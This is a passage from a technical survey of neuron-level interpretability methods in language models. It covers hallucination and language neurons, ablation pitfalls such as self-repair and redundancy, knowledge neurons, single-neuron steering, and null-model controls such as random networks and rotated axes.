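| 1 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 300 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Adding neurons averages out their private noise, but it can't remove the noise in the signal they share, so both columns approach the same limit. It takes fewer of the best neurons to get close to it. Real activations fit the idea of a shared signal fairly well. In the medical study, the layer's first principal component alone had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79.

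The signal isn't spread evenly across neurons. When Derogar Odolou and colleagues used only their lowest-ranked neurons, the AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.52. With low-ranked neurons whose activations varied a lot, it was only 0.57 to 0.60. A random set does well because it includes many neurons from the middle and top of the ranking.

For smaller sets, they compared 4 to 256 selected neurons with layer-matched random sets. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average in every model and at every size, with the largest advantage in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, selection helped up to 64 neurons in Mistral and, slightly, up to 128 in Llama, but never in Qwen. The selected neurons are a compact way to read the signal, but there is little reason to think the signal is specific to them.

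In the medical study, the probe may partly be detecting the type of question. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four question sets that differ greatly in difficulty. PMC-LLaMA, one of the medical models, got 75 percent of US medical licensing questions wrong but only 7 percent of a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. Based on their counts, a detector using only the question set would have an AUROC of 0.76 for this model, compared with the probe's 0.77. Probes trained and tested on a single set of exam questions scored about 0.6 on each of the two such sets. Almost any group of neurons can probably distinguish an exam question from a question about a paper, which would explain why random neurons did so well. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the question set alone would give an AUROC of only 0.67, so the probe's 0.86 must reflect something more.

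### Whether the same neurons turn up again

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The neurons they found could still detect hallucinations. In Gemma, nine neurons had an AUROC of 0.81 on TriviaQA and eight had 0.97 on BioASQ, but four had only 0.63 on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

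The set of selected neurons was much less stable. Of the 22 neurons the probe selected, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron it did not select. The probe's penalty tends to keep only one of several correlated neurons, and small changes to the data can change which one. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the overlap between selections (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either) averaged between 0.45 and 0.69. When they instead used a penalty that spreads weight among correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the selected neurons were still among the top-ranked neurons.

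No neuron was selected for all three datasets, but four were selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, far more than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons. A probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.87 on BioASQ. A probe trained on BioASQ reached only 0.63 on TriviaQA, so it may have learned something specific to BioASQ, such as which types of question the model gets wrong.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found much less transfer. Probes were trained on six kinds of task in five models, and their average AUROC was 0.783 on their own task and 0.563 on the others. The paper concludes that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. That may be true, but the tasks include judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, and the paper counts any wrong answer as a hallucination. A model that misjudges the tone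 of a sentence isn't necessarily inventing facts. The low transfer is therefore good evidence against a general "wrong answer" signal, but weaker evidence about hallucination in the usual sense.

### Whether changing the neurons changes the answers

Cavus and colleagues also tested the neurons by intervention, using 500 questions and five random seeds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

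| Model and dataset | Unchanged | H-neurons set to zero | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

They interpret this as confirmation that H-neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons, but their results don't fully support this. Their significance tests compare the zeroed model with the unchanged one, not with the random sets. In Gemma, zeroing random neurons loses 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for H-neurons, a difference of about five questions in 500.

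If H-neurons caused false answers, setting them to zero should raise accuracy, but accuracy fell in both models. The models may have declined to answer more often, which would lower accuracy because Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect. They would have to count refusals and false answers separately to test this.

Vankadaru and colleagues found that changing selected neurons moved the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096, which includes zero. Stronger interventions didn't make the answers more accurate. Targeted steering showed no significant advantage in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, including those with enough hallucinated answers for a reasonable test.

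The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the original claim. A handful of neurons can help predict a false answer, but many other sets can do the same, and nobody has shown that changing the selected neurons makes a model more truthful. These experiments intervened on small sets or a single layer, so wider interventions might still work. Other parts of the model can also compensate for a change and produce a null result, as the next section discusses.

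### Neurons that control language

Language-specific neurons are a more encouraging case. In 2024, Tang and colleagues proposed finding them by language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For each language k, they count how often a neuron's gate is positive, divide by the sum over all languages to get a share rₖ, and calculate

−Σ rₖ ln rₖ

A low value means the neuron is active mainly in one or a few languages. With seven languages, a neuron active on 30 percent of Chinese tokens and 1 percent of tokens in each other language scores 0.75. A neuron equally active in all seven languages scores ln 7, or 1.95. Like a probe, this score measures what activates the neuron, not the neuron's effect.

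Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, set these neurons to zero in LLaMA2-7B and found almost no effect on multiple-choice tests. Removing the "English" neurons left accuracy on MMLU, an English exam, at 45.8 percent after rounding. Removing the "Vietnamese" neurons raised accuracy on Vietnamese reading comprehension from 37.2 to 38.3 percent. Their own method, CRANE, instead selects neurons by estimated contribution to the output, and removing its Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy to 22.3 percent.

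Le and Li take this as evidence that their neurons are language-specific, but the evidence is mixed. Removing the same Vietnamese neurons also lowered MMLU accuracy by 10.6 points. For Chinese, removing CRANE's neurons lowered accuracy from 34.7 to 33.1 percent, while removing random ones lowered it further, to 31.7 percent. Guessing gives about 25 percent on these tests, so a model that starts at 35 percent can lose only about 10 points before it reaches chance.

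Multiple-choice questions are also an odd test of control of language, because the model only has to pick an option. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026, *Decodable but Not Detachable*) instead measured the loss on ordinary text. They selected neurons by activation alone, ranking them by their average activation in one domain as a share of their total across English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They set the top 2 percent for each domain to zero in three models.

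The damage was almost entirely limited to the intended domain. In Mistral-7B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese text by 8.58 more than removing random neurons did, which typically makes the correct token about 5,000 times less likely. The loss on English text rose by 0.013. Selecting neurons by activation can therefore find ones that the model uses, if the test measures the right behaviour.

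The same method failed for school subjects. A probe identified the subject of a question, such as biomedicine or the humanities, with more than 85 percent accuracy. Yet none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had more than 60 percent of its activation in one of four subject groups, and removing the most selective neurons did not cause damage that was clearly specific to each subject. The models encode the subject of a question without having separate neurons for it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that training creates separate neurons only where the text uses different tokens, as in Chinese and English, whereas biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary.

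The random control in these experiments does not match the size of the change. Zeroing neurons selected for being unusually active in Chinese removes more activation on Chinese text than zeroing random neurons does, so some extra damage is to be expected. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem by moving random neurons by as many standard deviations as the selected ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the random neurons raised the loss by an average of 0.013 on the target language and the same on other languages. Changing the selected neurons raised it by 1.198 on the target language and 0.006 on other languages.

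This study also explains what LAPE misses. A gate that is positive on every token in every language gets the highest possible entropy, even if it averages 5 on English and 1 on everything else. LAPE also ignores differences among negative values. The newer method compares the full distributions of gate values and selects a neuron if its distribution for one language, or a small group of languages, overlaps little with the rest. Replacing the selected English neurons' gate values with their averages over the other languages raised the loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47, whereas doing the same to the English neurons that LAPE found had no measurable effect. Almost no neurons were specific to Chinese alone, but replacing the gate values of a set shared with Japanese raised the Chinese loss by 1.24.

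The researchers then tried to switch the language in which the model writes. LAPE's English neurons controlled the language in only one direction. Using them to switch into English put 97 percent of outputs in the right language, compared with 1 percent for switching out of English. Using neurons whose gates are usually negative on English text raised the rate for switching out to 75 percent. On reading comprehension, intervening on LAPE's neurons lowered accuracy by 2.75 points in the target language and 0.07 in the others, so Le and Li's near-zero results don't hold for every model and test.

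Even a successful intervention may not justify the neuron's label. Armstrong and colleagues also tested their models on English math word problems. Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did, a larger effect than removing the English neurons had in any of the three models. The models evidently use the code neurons for arithmetic in English too, so the label is too narrow.

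## What switching neurons off can show

When changing a neuron's activation changes a behaviour, researchers often call the neuron "responsible" for that behaviour. The word can mean any of three claims, and each needs its own test.

- A neuron is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. To test this, a researcher replaces its activation with a value that carries no information about the behaviour, such as its mean over singular and plural prompts, and checks whether the model still picks the right verb.
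- A neuron is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour by itself. The researcher copies its activation on "The parents" into a run on "The parent" and checks whether the model now prefers "are".
- A neuron is specific if removing it damages this behaviour and little else. The researcher makes the same replacement on other tasks and measures the damage there.

A set of neurons is necessary if its completeness is near 0, and sufficient if its faithfulness is near 1 with the other neurons held at their means. Necessity, sufficiency and specificity don't guarantee one another. For example, a neuron that helps predict every word is necessary for agreement but not specific to it.

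Accuracy alone can make a neuron look specific to one task when it isn't. Suppose removing a neuron lowers the correct answer's logit by 1 on every task. If the model normally prefers the right verb by 0.5 logits and the right capital city by 5, it will now get every verb wrong and every capital right. Researchers should therefore compare changes in logits or loss as well as accuracy.

### When removing a neuron changes nothing

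Suppose two neurons, D and E, both have an activation of 1 on plural prompts and 0 on singular ones, and together they give "are" an advantage of 4 logits. The table shows what happens when one or both are set to 0 on a plural prompt, for three ways later layers might combine them.

| Neurons removed | 4 × the larger activation | 2 × the sum | 4 × the smaller activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
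| D | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, either neuron alone is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing both destroys it, but removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests neurons one at a time will conclude that neither matters. In the last case, the model needs both neurons, so removing either one destroys the behaviour, and each appears to account for the whole effect.

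Unlike switching neurons off, switching them on (the sufficiency test) detects interchangeable neurons but misses those that work only together. If the researcher switches on only D in a singular prompt, the advantage is 4 in the first case, 2 in the second and 0 in the third.

Testing every pair is impractical because a layer of 14,336 neurons has about 103 million pairs. A researcher can instead remove the top 20 neurons together and then restore them one at a time. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the effects of removing each neuron alone, some of the neurons can compensate for each other.

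### Self-repair

Later parts of a model can also offset the effect of removing an earlier part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's original answer.

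A later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so a layer that directly contributed 2.0 logits would seem to contribute only 0.6. The compensation was also fairly regular. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed contribution explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation.

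In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads and measured the effect on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the loss, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

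Part of the repair needs no response from any later layer. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers the divisor to S′ and enlarges everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

If the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21. The 2 percent change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair. Zero ablation changes the divisor the most.

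Single neurons can also produce self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds to its output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10 percent of a head's direct contribution in more than 40 percent of the cases examined. The neurons that do this vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 percent of tokens.

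Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such neurons do not react to damage at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two "core" neurons in each that accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the margin between the two answers. They then varied the core's activation gradually. If it is a on a statement and a′ on the opposite statement, setting it to v gives a dose of

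λ = 2(v − (a + a′)/2) / (a − a′)

A dose of λ = 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it midway between its values for the two statements, and −1 replaces it with the value from the opposite statement. Within this range, the contributions of 68 of the 81 downstream units tested, which included neurons and parts of attention heads, changed almost linearly with λ. For 52 of the 68, the contribution rose as the core's signal weakened. In the unmodified Gemma-2-9B, neuron 7,088 in layer 38 contributed 2.1 logits against the right answer. This contribution shrank as the core's signal weakened, and eventually changed sign to favor the right answer.

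Ahmad and colleagues call these units counterweights. The Gemma neuron's negative contribution before any intervention identifies it as one. The straight line alone does not show that a unit opposes the core. In the first column of the two-neuron table, E's measured effect also rises in a straight line, from 0 to 4, as D's activation falls from 1 to 0, even though E opposes nothing. Some other units had almost no effect in the unmodified model, so they could be redundant. All 81 units come from the true-or-false task, and the researchers chose them because their output vectors promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. In a task where GPT-2 small must work out who receives an object, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the same straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights.

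Self-repair matters most for neurons with modest effects. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components are usually so much more important than the rest that even a large underestimate would not hide them, though it could cause a borderline component to be missed. Reporting a neuron's direct contribution alongside the effect of removing it lets readers see where the two differ.

### When removing a neuron damages too much

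Ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's role, especially when the replacement value is zero. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which pushes the model towards "false" more strongly than swapping in the neuron's activation from the false statement would. On the false statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of 2, which strengthens the correct signal. In both cases, the ablation pushes the model towards "false" instead of removing the neuron's signal.

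The dose becomes extreme when the two activations are close together. If they are 3 and 2.8, zeroing the neuron on the first statement gives a dose of −29. For matched pairs, setting the neuron to the midpoint of the two activations avoids this problem. Setting it to its mean over the whole dataset is neutral on average but can still be far from neutral for a particular pair.

Removing some neurons damages everything a model does. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons by running four prompts, one each on general knowledge, mathematics, code and a multilingual task. They kept the units with the strongest average activation on all four and zeroed more and more of them until the model collapsed. They call these units keystone neurons, though each is a row or column of a weight matrix, which can be anywhere in the model, including attention. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct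 collapsed after losing 90 units, or 0.0072 percent of its total.

The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Every ablation of a given model zeroes the same number of units.

| Units set to zero | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 75.7% | 74.8% |
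| Keystone neurons | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 70.6% | 48.6% | 74.5% | 68.8% |
| Random, all from one type of matrix | 70.2–71.8% | 45.0–49.8% | 74.0–79.5% | 62.8–76.4% |
| Large weight norm | 67.6% | 29.5% | 45.2% | 10.8% |

Neither the type of matrix nor the norm (the length of a unit's weight vector) explains the collapse. But switching off units with large norms did far more damage than switching off random ones, and in Qwen it removed most of the model's mathematical ability. If a researcher's "arithmetic neurons" have large norms, switching them off could easily do more damage than switching off a random set, even if they have nothing to do with arithmetic. A comparison set should therefore match the selected neurons in norm as well as in layer and type.

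Ji and colleagues had to zero about 144,000 random units before Llama's accuracy fell to zero on all four of their benchmarks. Replacing the keystone activations with constants, either their average over a response or their value on the first generated token, caused the same collapse as zeroing them. This suggests that their exact values matter, whereas a constant could replace the massive activations described earlier. However, both constants came from generated text, so if the replacement also covered the prompt's first token, it could have erased the massive activations there, as zeroing does.

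A model can score zero on a benchmark without losing all its knowledge. Zero on a multiple-choice exam is worse than guessing, so the model has probably stopped giving readable answers. In Qwen3-8B, removing the keystone neurons reduced all four benchmark scores to zero, but the model could still predict ordinary web text fairly well, with perplexity (e raised to the average loss, so lower is better) rising only from 15.7 to 19.5.

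When Ji and colleagues repeated the search on five separate groups of prompts, the lists of neurons for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct overlapped by 97 percent on average. A search by activation on any one task may therefore return some of these same neurons. Repeating the selection on unrelated prompts will show which ones they are.

### The long tail of random damage

Switching off even a random set of neurons occasionally does great damage, which makes random sets harder to use as a control. Wilam found this in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained to write code. For each feature of Python, Wilam zeroed the 5 percent of neurons that responded most strongly to it and measured the loss where the grammar determines the next token, such as the colon after "try".

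For 14 of 16 features, removing these neurons raised the loss more than removing a random set of the same size did on average. The median difference was 0.40. For "try" it was 5.95, which typically makes the correct token about 380 times less likely. But a few random sets included neurons that the model depends on heavily. The spread in loss grew as Wilam drew more sets, so a result can't be described as a number of standard deviations above random.

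Suppose switching off a random set of neurons raises the loss by about 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02, for 99 percent of sets, and by 5 for the other 1 percent. A researcher who draws 20 random sets has an 82 percent chance of drawing none of the rare ones. In that case, a selected set that raises the loss by 0.30 would seem to be more than 12 standard deviations above the random mean. With the rare sets included, the true standard deviation is about 0.49, and the same result is only 0.4 standard deviations above the true mean.

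Using ranks avoids the problem. Wilam compared each feature's neurons with 320 random sets. For 8 of the 16 features, switching off the selected neurons did more damage than switching off any random set, which gives the smallest possible p-value, 1/321 or about 0.003. This stays just below 0.05 after correcting for 16 tests, since 16/321 is 0.0498. With 319 sets, no feature could have had a corrected p-value below 0.05.

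The random sets had as many neurons as the selected ones, but the effect of switching neurons off also depends on how large their activations are. When Wilam used a cruder standardisation, which let in neurons whose activations are large merely because of position in the prompt, the median difference rose from 0.40 to 0.73. More damage therefore does not mean that a method has found neurons more closely related to the feature.

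### Knowledge neurons

The best-known dispute about single neurons concerns the claim in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) that a few neurons express a fact such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". This is the early use of integrated gradients on BERT mentioned above. Each fact had about nine phrasings, and a neuron counted for a phrasing if its score was at least a fifth of the highest. To be kept, a neuron had to count for a certain share of the phrasings. The researchers adjusted that share until each relation averaged two to five neurons per fact, out of BERT's 36,864.

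Setting these neurons to zero lowered the correct answer's probability by 29 percent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent. Changing neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect. The selected neurons contribute to the answer, but the test does not show that they are necessary, because the correct answer will often still be the most probable after a 29 percent drop, such as from 0.60 to 0.43.

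Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' output vectors. If t is the word embedding of the old answer and t′ that of the new one, each edit replaced the output vector wᵢ with

wᵢ − t + 8t′

Editing the selected neurons made the new answer the model's top choice for 34.4 percent of facts, while editing random neurons did so for none. This is weak evidence that the selected neurons stored the old facts. The edit writes the new answer into a neuron's output vector, so it can work on any neuron that is active on the prompt. Most random neurons probably aren't active, so a fairer control would edit neurons with similar activations on the same prompts.

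Their evidence for specificity is better. Zeroing the output vectors of 20 neurons associated with places of birth raised perplexity by 107 percent on birthplace prompts and by 1 percent on other relations. For work locations, the increases were 141 and 10 percent. The neurons seem to be tied partly to the relation and not just to the individual fact, since two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations.

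A specificity test has to measure both how far switching off a neuron suppresses the target knowledge and how well other knowledge survives. Switching off a neuron with no effect on anything would preserve other knowledge perfectly, so a high preservation score alone doesn't show specificity. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) scores neurons on both measures. An older method had the best score for preserving other knowledge but suppressed the target less.

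Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words the search had not used, such as "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, which is not grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns.

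Editing the neurons changed the probabilities but overturned at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. Niu and colleagues also cite tests in which Dai and colleagues' method changed between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of facts, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of which words go together, which they distinguish from knowledge. The low rates are strong evidence that a fact doesn't depend on just a handful of neurons. The edited neurons may still be important, because other neurons may carry the same information. Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts usually depend on many neurons fits this reading.

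ROME, a later editing method, changes an MLP's weights instead of a few neurons. In tests by Niu and colleagues, it made the requested change at least 96 percent of the time, but the changes were narrow. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". We would expect this if the model stores each wording separately, but then there is no single stored fact for an edit to change.

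The developers of ROME chose where to edit by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model gave a wrong answer, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought the right answer back. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that tracing results did not always match the effects of ROME's edits, so the layer that tracing identifies may not be the best one to edit.

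This makes sense because tracing is used to find states that carry the fact in the existing computation, while an edit succeeds if the new weights can override that computation. Suppose layer 15 adds 4 logits to "Ottawa" and layer 25 normally adds none. An edit that makes layer 25 subtract 4 from "Ottawa" and add 4 to "Rome" will change the answer, even though layer 25 never held the original fact. An edit's success or failure therefore doesn't confirm or refute a claim about where the model stored a fact.

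### Pushing single neurons

Amplifying a neuron can produce more striking results than removing it. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* catalogues the model's answers to "Who are you?" for each of its 442,368 MLP neurons. Each neuron's output vector was added to the residual stream in one run and subtracted in another. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, the model answered, "I am a smallpox virus."

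In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9 percent, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. A researcher who picks 20 neurons at random and pushes each in both directions should therefore expect about 1.5 such personas, and the chance of at least one is about 79 percent if the results are independent. Finding one such persona is very little evidence that a neuron is special.

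The pushes were also large, with the added vector up to 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector at that layer. If the two are at right angles, the largest push makes the sum 1.6 times as long as the original, so the next rescaling step reduces the original signal to 62 percent of its strength. The experiment therefore tests what happens when one direction dominates the stream, which a neuron may never cause in normal use. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect depends on using a neuron's output vector.

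The base rate is approximate. Neuron Persona Library used a language model to label the replies, with no human check, and tried up to four strengths per push, keeping the strongest that gave a coherent reply. In a rerun of 580 clear personas with different groupings of prompts, 536 reappeared. The rate also applies only to this question and model, so a researcher who uses a different prompt or a weaker push has to measure it again.

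The comparison should closely match the claim. For the smallpox neuron, a researcher could count how many other neurons in the same layer, at the same strength, make the model claim to be a virus or a disease. That number will be much smaller than the number of neurons that produce any persona, so the result may be unusual after all. Showing that the neuron is related to smallpox in normal use would take different evidence, such as its activations on medical text and how much worse the model's predictions about smallpox get when the neuron's activation is held at its mean.

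## Testing a finding against random networks, rotated axes and other training runs

If an analysis finds a mechanism in a network that cannot contain one, its other findings are less trustworthy. Researchers can check for this with a null model, a version of the network or the data that lacks the claimed mechanism. They run the whole analysis on it, from choosing a layer to labeling neurons, and see whether the analysis still finds a mechanism.

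In the best-known example, from brain imaging, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with a language model. The researchers gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. In each layer, they correlated the principal components of these averages with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05, and a probe classified the reviews more accurately than chance, even though the network had never been trained.

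A correction for multiple tests would remove the spurious components, but it wouldn't account for the probe's success. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and the average of those vectors partly preserves which words occurred. A probe can learn from this average that "dreadful" tends to appear in bad reviews. The information is real, but it comes from the text and the probe's training.

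### Beating chance and beating a random network

The paper separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result would change with other prompts or another random seed, or it is the luckiest of thousands.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, as when a researcher describes ten neurons but thousands share the effect.
- Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well. If either of two neurons can produce a behaviour alone, "neuron D does it" and "neuron E does it" both pass a sufficiency test.
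- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher measures whether a neuron predicts grammatical number but claims that the model computes or uses it there.

Corrections and larger samples deal with the first problem, and null models help mainly with the last. None of these solves the third, which requires more varied interventions.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 prompts, and the best neuron in a layer has a correlation of 0.40 with grammatical number. That is well above the cut-off of about 0.15, which is corrected for testing 14,336 neurons. The researcher then gives the model new random weights 100 times and records the best correlation in the same layer each time. If 30 of the 100 reach 0.40, the p-value, calculated as in a permutation test, is 31/101, or 0.31. The neuron does correlate with number, but untrained networks often contain a neuron that correlates with it just as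 strongly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

| Task | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer does better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Every layer does better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
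| Coordinates of places, Pythia-160M | Even the word embeddings do better | The final layers are significantly better |

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the result in the first row. Its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, though not enough to be significant. In the third task, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates. The random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer, while the trained layers slightly improved it. The fair measure of what the layers learned is therefore the gap between the trained and random versions, which is much smaller than the gap between the trained version and guessing.

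A probe sometimes scores almost as well on an untrained network as on the trained one. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one.

### Readable features in random transformers

Automated labels can have the same problem. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. A language model labeled 100 features from each SAE. It then received passages with some tokens marked and used each label to judge whether the right tokens were marked. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

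The labels for the random networks may have been correct, since many of the features fired on only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation. Scores then fell to near chance.

The entropy of a feature's activation over different tokens did distinguish trained networks from random ones. This entropy is low when most of the activation falls on a few tokens. It rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. A label such as "the word Tuesday" is therefore weaker evidence of learned computation than one that covers many different words with the same grammatical role.

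These results are about SAE features, and the gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. But the same control is easy to run on neurons. At the price Choi and colleagues reported, labelling 100 neurons in a randomised copy of the model would cost less than five dollars.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. Their partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. However, one of their baselines still allows some learning. Each direction can move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point falls to 0.8, so it can have a component of up to 0.6 along a learned direction. The experiment is good evidence that these scores aren't enough to validate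 an SAE's features, but weaker evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

### What each null isolates

Null models answer different questions depending on what they destroy and what they keep.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled among prompts | The model and its activations | Is the relation to the label more than luck? |
| All weights random | Architecture, tokens and text | Did training add anything? |
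| Random layers, trained embeddings | The learned word vectors | Did the layers add anything to the word vectors? |
| One layer reinitialised | All the other layers | Did this layer learn something, or does it pass on earlier work? |
| Early checkpoint | Architecture and whatever the model learned first | Did the effect appear along with the behaviour? |
| Activations rotated at random | All the linear information in the layer | Are neurons better units than arbitrary directions? |

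Shuffling labels is often the least demanding of these tests. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations and found that every concept passed a shuffling test easily. The concepts varied smoothly over space, and shuffling destroyed that smoothness, so the test compared them with patterns no network would produce. Shuffling labels token by token causes the same problem when the labels stay the same throughout a document.

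Reinitialising one layer is a demanding test of what a neuron encodes, because even random gate vectors pick up some of the information already in the residual stream. A "number neuron" in the trained layer has to do better than the best of 14,336 random neurons with the same input.

The scale of the random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. The resulting networks resembled the trained ones more closely than networks with Pythia's initial weights did, so they were a stricter baseline.

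### Rotating the axes

A researcher rotates a layer's activations by multiplying the vector of 14,336 values by a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. Each new coordinate is a mixture of all the neurons. The rotation changes only results about single coordinates, and an ordinary linear probe on the whole layer does equally well before and after because it can undo the rotation.

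Suppose the activations are independent with equal variance, and their best linear combination has a correlation of 0.6 with grammatical number. The best rotated coordinate has a correlation of about 0.02, whether one neuron carries the whole signal or all the neurons share it equally. A single neuron carrying the whole signal has a correlation of 0.6. If the neurons share it equally, each has a correlation of only 0.005, so they are no better than arbitrary directions, although the layer carries the same amount of information.

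Early tests of this kind were discouraging. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues later found the same in BERT, though the units they studied were not MLP neurons.

The comparison has to treat neurons and rotated coordinates alike. A rotated coordinate mixes thousands of activations, so it is rarely close to zero, while many neurons are close to zero on most tokens. Reading every non-zero activation would therefore automatically favour neurons. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* identifies a similar problem with learned features, whose built-in threshold removes weak activations that neurons and random directions keep. Using the top 1 percent of activations for every unit avoids this. Standardising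 the neurons before rotating also helps, because otherwise a few neurons with large variance can dominate all the new coordinates.

### Whether random networks are too weak an opponent

A trained network differs from a random one in almost every way, so a stronger result in the trained network may be only weak evidence for a specific mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls removing artefacts that also appear in random networks "a low bar".

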